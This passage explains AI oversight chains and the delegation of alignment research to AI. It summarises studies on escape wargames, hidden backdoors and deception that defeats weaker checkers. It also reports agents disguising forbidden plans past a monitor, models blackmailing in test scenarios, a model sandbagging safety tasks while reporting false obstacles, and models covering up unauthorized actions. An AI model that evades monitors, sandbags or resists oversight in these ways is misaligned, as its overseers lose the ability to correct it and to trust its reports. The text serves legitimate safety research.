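Shared errors can be less harmful than independent ones. If the only thing that could break any link were a single flaw with a 1% chance of existing, the chain would hold 99% of the time, whatever its length. Shared errors do harm by removing the benefit of a second opinion. If three checkers each miss one error in ten, they will all miss the same error one time in a thousand if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are identical.

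There is evidence that AI systems share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for chance agreement. They also had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known right answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

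A chain of AIs is difficult to design because each AI must be similar enough to the next to understand it but different enough to notice its mistakes. Safety statistics might not reveal when they are too similar. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), when AI workers and AI checkers have the same weaknesses, the proportion of work that appears properly checked can hold steady while actual safety falls.

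Each overseer must also be independent of the AI it oversees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of an argument that certain AI systems are incapable of scheming, points out that AI may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. An untrustworthy system could then attack the oversight. In a chain, AI 7 should not help write the software AI 6 uses to monitor it.

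### Whether people can follow the reports

People can learn whether AI 20 is trustworthy without understanding it. AI 19 can assess it and pass a verdict to AI 18, and so on down to AI 1, which tells people. But the reasons for the verdict may depend on a concept that, say, AI 13 understands and AI 12 does not. AI 12 and the AIs below it can then pass on the verdict but cannot check the reasoning behind it. People have to take the verdict on trust, relying on each of these AIs having been right to trust the one above it.

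Armstrong's procedure also requires people to judge possible futures from descriptions they can follow. A true description can still determine their judgment by what it leaves out. "Nobody is ever lonely" and "most people talk only to machines" might both be true of the same future, and people who heard only one of these might judge it differently depending on which one they heard. An honest AI would try to mention both, but it would have to know which facts people would consider important. Longer descriptions omit less but are harder to take in.

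People could test the reporting by having a trusted AI plant a flaw in a copy of AI 10, without telling the AIs below, and seeing whether a clear warning arrived. A successful test would give them some confidence that the chain reports flaws of that type, but little evidence that it would report flaws nobody had thought to plant.

The number of reports is also a problem. The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument warn that AI systems can generate more output than people can realistically review, and that people look less carefully as their trust grows. In one of the earlier versions on LessWrong, the superintelligence at the top of the chain waits for consent from the people at the bottom before it acts. If people can properly study ten proposals a day, it can take only ten actions a day. Approving proposals without studying them would let it act more often, but that consent would add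 no protection.

### Weaker overseers in four games

Nobody has built Armstrong's chain. The closest experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that weaker judges, helped by AI, can supervise more capable systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds and calculated what would happen if each system oversaw the next.

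They used language models as both overseers and opponents in four games, and rated each model in each role with the Elo system that chess players use. For general ability they took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In Elo ratings, a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the system at the top were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

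| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The success rate for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success rates fell further for larger gaps. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year.

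The games differed in which side gained more from greater capability. On the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Wargames, too, capability helped the monitors but not the escapees. Backdoor Code was more worrying, because capability helped the attackers more than the auditors. Even there, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding working backdoors from the auditor.

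Engels and colleagues also calculated how many steps a chain should have. Extra steps make each gap smaller but create more opportunities to fail. Their formula can be applied to an invented game in which an overseer beats a system of equal general ability 99% of the time, but a system 800 points above it only half the time. Dividing the 800 points equally gives these results:

| Number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
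|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 78% |

Five steps are best in this example. With 20 steps, each overseer checks a system only 40 points above it, but even an overseer checking its equal fails 1% of the time, and each added step is another chance to fail. Armstrong's rule that steps should be small therefore helps only up to a point, unless the checks become more reliable as the steps shrink.

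If the opponent has the advantage even at equal ability, a single step is generally best, because each extra step adds a contest the overseer will probably lose. Results for Backdoor Code were mixed, with two steps best over a limited range of gaps in ability and one step best for larger gaps.

These calculations assume that each step is independent, and the researchers never ran a whole chain. They acknowledge that in practice errors at one step could make later errors more or less likely. They also point out that the world may have to pass such a test repeatedly. If each new chain holds 82% of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls below half after four chains.

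### Weak teachers and strong students

An overseer in these games has to catch a stronger system, but it might also be able to train one. OpenAI tested this in a study that is now mainly of historical interest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a superintelligence:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
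2. They trained the large model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 75% after learning from it but could have scored 90% with correct answers. Training has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 recovered about that much on language tasks when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability taught it, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident. It did much worse at learning to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what developers need for alignment.

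For chess puzzles, the best method used models of intermediate size, each teaching the next. This is quite close to a chain, but it passed on chess skill rather than honesty.

A student can outdo its teacher because it learned much of what it needs in earlier training, and the teacher only has to draw that knowledge out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this mathematically for small networks. Burns and colleagues warned that drawing out knowledge may have been artificially easy in their experiments, because the large model's training text already included examples of people performing these tasks well. There are no such examples of superhuman performance. A future model may also be better at predicting what its human supervisors will say, and could learn to repeat their errors instead of giving the right answer.

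Later research has improved the results and also shown how fragile they are. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, the student often did worse than its teachers. Their method, which uses several weak teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model can ignore its teacher on questions it can already answer, and this method also outperformed earlier ones.

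The largest improvement came in 2026 from AI agents doing the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models, while the agents found methods that recovered 97%. A chain of AIs would need methods that still work on much larger models, but when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on such a model, with the company's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

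### Systems that try to mislead their checker

The students in these experiments had gaps in their knowledge and a teacher that made mistakes, but they had no aims of their own to protect and were not trying to deceive anyone. Success on such a task shows that a weak supervisor can draw out a strong system's abilities, but not that it could detect a strong system that was hiding something.

Yang and colleagues looked for deception directly. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), they described strong models that appear to behave as their weak supervisors expect but misbehave in areas the supervisors cannot see or evaluate. They called this weak-to-strong deception. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concedes that such deception might defeat its own method, which relies on correctly judging what the strong model knows.

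The games that Engels's team used include an opponent that tries to win by deceit, but only because the researchers told it to. A model playing an escaping AI for five rounds may not act as it would if it wanted to escape. The researchers thought it would be more realistic to train models to deceive over a long period, but they could not retrain many of the models because they were proprietary. Their debates also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

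A checker that can find 99% of accidental mistakes may be unable to find deliberately hidden malicious code. If the checker can understand 99 of a program's 100 parts, and a mistake is equally likely to be in any part, it has a 99% chance of being able to find the mistake. But a system that knows which part the checker cannot understand will put its malicious code there every time, reducing that chance to zero. Tests with accidental errors would never reveal this weakness.

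A single successful deception could be enough to defeat the whole chain. If AI 7 deceives AI 6, it can build an AI 8 that shares its aims, and AI 8 can build an AI 9. Every report from the AIs above AI 6 will then be reassuring. AI 6 could still discover the deception by examining AI 8 and AI 9 itself, but they are harder for it to understand than AI 7, which has already fooled it.

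## Experiments on handing alignment work to AI

Armstrong proposed a long series of AIs, but the leading laboratories have adopted a plan that needs only one to start. They want to build an AI of roughly human ability and have it do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The AI would work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, and people would check its results.

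### From OpenAI's team to current plans

OpenAI's alignment methods relied on people supervising AI, but it did not expect people to be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In July 2023, it therefore announced a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who co-led the project, said in an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would train the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a deadline of mid-2027.

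Unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, an AI that does alignment research does not have to rewrite itself. It can propose a training method, which people can test on another model before relying on it. But if people adopt its methods, it helps shape the goals of its successors, so an AI researcher with bad goals could do as much harm as a seed AI with bad goals.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had resigned. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked with Wen and colleagues on the agents that found better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, those agents did a total of 800 hours of research for about $18,000.

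The laboratories have since made broader plans to automate research. The Decoder reported in December 2025, in *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, that OpenAI aims to release an autonomous research assistant by 2028. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a gradual handover of alignment research. Developers would use AI agents to build safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. They would automate more of the research each time, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperformed people at every relevant task.

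That point had not arrived by late 2026. Anthropic's researchers had run most of the experiments on automating alignment, but the company still moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delayed training its next leading model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei, also called for laws that would limit recursive self-improvement.

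### Repairing faults that people can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available language models. They chose faults for which researchers already had tests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
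2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also an AI, read the code. It rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents posted their scores and code where the others could see them, and started again. This went on for up to 48 hours.

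The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a score of zero. They also threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. These were the best results:

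| Fault | What the model did | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Stated something it knew to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in material it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape what it wrote | 60% |
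| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Because the agents could have found methods that worked only on those tests, Chen and colleagues hid one more test for each fault from them. The leading method improved the model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault.

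For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For jailbreaks, the best human idea that passed the ability checks closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. For sycophancy, it closed 12%, compared with 26% for the agents. In another 30 runs, the agents started from the human ideas and did no better than when they chose their own direction.

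The contest was uneven because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing how those ideas performed, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. The comparison does show that AI can search through training methods on a scale that would be unaffordable with human researchers, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

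One smaller experiment comes close to a link in Armstrong's chain. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

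So a weaker model can improve the measured behaviour of a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, and the audit covered only the ten faults. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks, which a model would undergo on its way to superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted a method unchanged to try for a better score through random variation. In eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

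People may also struggle to keep up with honest agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The agents often raised the score they were given without achieving the purpose of the task.

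### Judging research that has no score

No existing test measures whether a superintelligence will be friendly. Much of the research on that question consists of forecasts and arguments, and somebody has to decide which are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can make such decisions.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model taking the test gets two proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

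Before they talked, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They disagreed partly because some had misread a proposal and partly because they had different views on whether a technique would work. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the answers on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

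The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answers 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, that figure could easily be off by ten points. The other models, including some that led on other benchmarks, scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest effort to 60% at its highest.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

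Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* in November 2026 that once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and have dropped below chance. A model that guessed would score about 50%, so a score reliably below that suggests the model has a consistent preference that differs from the experts'. Mowshowitz thinks one explanation could be a difference in research philosophy, since the "right" answers are partly a matter of opinion.

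TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may have been wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the models had done little reasoning and could not search the web. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AI judges research badly, and better evidence that people don't yet have a reliable way to find out whether it judges well.

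AI now outperforms human experts at research decisions that experiments can check. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI wrote the code. Sherburn counted a researcher who reached an expert's score with half as much computation as having twice the expert's judgement. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the judgement of the best human attempts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Researchers working on these problems can change course because a bad decision soon leads to a disappointing result, which might not happen with a bad decision about how to align a superintelligence.

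### Whether good behaviour carries over

An automated researcher would have to be trustworthy in work that its training did not cover. Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas, which showed earlier how narrowly a model can learn, also suggest what makes training carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional situations where an AI could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong 22% of the time.

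Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well. This lowered the figure only to 15%. When they replaced the answers with ones in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much data.

They got the same improvement with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million by training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI in these conversations was never in a position to do anything wrong itself. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit the company's written principles, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

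Kutasov and colleagues traced the original problem to a gap in the model's training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from text that included science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the company's principles and on stories of AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

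Two released models illustrate the risk of training a model on situations too similar to its test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, and the blackmail test alone would not have shown this.

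Seven months later, the same company's interpretability researchers were less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

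The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team found training that carries over to new contexts better than the obvious approach does, while Lindsey describes what usually happens with more capable models and in real use. Lindsey's observation matters more for a guarantee, because a single context in which the training fails may be enough to break it. The change from giving advice to acting in a story is also small compared with the change from a model of about human ability to a superintelligence.

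### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and a seed AI might train its successor the same way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that reading such text first and removing anything objectionable does not always make it safe to train on.

Researchers instructed a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered "owl" about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a new model trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to ordinary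 questions about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for models trained on numbers from harmless sources.

A toy model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student both start with both parameters at 0. The answer to the owl question is the first parameter, and the answer to a number question is the sum of the two. Changing the teacher's first parameter to 1 gives it a preference for owls. Its answer to the number question also becomes 1, while the student's is still 0. Training the student to match the teacher's answer to the number question raises both of the student's parameters equally, say to 0.1. The student's answer to the owl question therefore also rises to 0.1, although nobody trained it on owls.

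The transfer depends on the two models starting out the same. If the student's answer to the owl question were instead the first parameter minus the second, the same training would leave it at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a small training step, and their experiments were consistent with it. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

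An AI that trains a copy of itself meets this condition. Its friendliness might pass to the copy unintentionally, but so might a flaw, and a person reading the training data would see neither. Chen's team did not let their agents use their own answers as training data, which happened to prevent most of this transfer. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, the winning examples came from simple templates and public collections. People who want an AI to improve its successor may need a similar rule.

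### Poor work on safety tasks

A less direct way for an AI to influence its successors is to do safety research badly. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. To investigate, they gave the model matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. It met about 10% of the hidden requirements on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others.

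The motive is unclear. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might have found the tasks suspicious and been unwilling to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the difference by half, which fits that explanation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this effect.

Whatever the cause, OpenAI's usual safeguards missed it. In most of these sessions the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do poor work, and the programs that monitor for misconduct did not flag it. Slow progress is also hard to recognise as a fault in research, where most ideas fail anyway. A laboratory that relied on such a model might conclude that the safety problem was harder than it is, or that a promising method did not work.

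### The argument over delegation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case for delegation in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, which may have to be done very fast, and that people are slow and few. If they could safely build an AI that did alignment research as well as the top human experts, they would do at least as well as they could have done alone, and much sooner. In a talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he adds that the alternative may be to hold back AI development a great deal.

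The plan is attractive partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Leike made this point in 2022, when he proposed building an AI just good enough to help with alignment research. If checking is also easier in alignment, people could still supervise an automated researcher that is better than they are.

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is much harder to check than other research, and suggests that AI start with experiments, whose results give people evidence for checking its work. Much of the effort would go into better ways to evaluate AI, including ways to detect scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its overseers. People could then use these methods to supervise research that depends more on argument.

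Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that a fairly limited AI might help people see what goes on inside neural networks, but that would not be enough to solve the problems people found there. They think an AI able to solve the alignment of superintelligence would itself be intelligent enough to be dangerous. People could not safely act on its advice without already having good reason to trust it, and they would be consulting it to learn how to build an AI that deserves such trust. Bensinger made much the same objection in 2013 to asking a superintelligence to explain friendliness.

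Supporters can reply that the trust required is limited. An AI of about human level could be useful without perfect goals, as a human researcher can, provided that it cannot escape and that people check its work. They would trust its method because the method passed their tests, even if they did not trust the AI. This reply works only if human-level ability is enough to solve the problem and people can tell a real solution from a merely plausible one.

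The researchers in TASTE agreed only 53% of the time. That is a worrying sign for the second condition, even though they had little time and were judging proposals, which are harder to assess than finished results. Soares saw the GPT-6 Astra episode as further evidence. He said such a surprise shows that developers do not know what is going on inside the model, and that they should back off instead of letting AI improve itself.

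Bowkis and colleagues think delegating alignment work to AI could end in disaster even if no AI is scheming. A decision to trust a new model will rest on many pieces of research, and they point out that these will share assumptions and methods. The agents that produce the research will also share parameters and training data. Suppose fifty studies find a model honest, and all of them rely on its written reasoning to reveal any deceit. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can also deceive without writing anything down, fifty such studies provide little more assurance than one.

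Human researchers share assumptions too, so Bowkis's argument is a reason for caution about any safety case. But automation makes it easy to produce a lot of agreement quickly. A laboratory under pressure to release a model could have thousands of reassuring pages from its agents before anyone had time to question the assumptions the agents shared.

The experiments favour delegation where people can measure success. If an AI proposes a way to make models less deceptive, people can try it on small models within hours and then test it on larger ones, as Chen's team did. But if the AI also argues that the method will still work on a superintelligence that can recognise every test, they can't check this by experiment and must judge the argument itself. They could ask for a proof, but only of a claim that can be stated exactly. For everything else they would rely on their own judgement or another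 AI's, and neither has yet been shown to be reliable on such questions.
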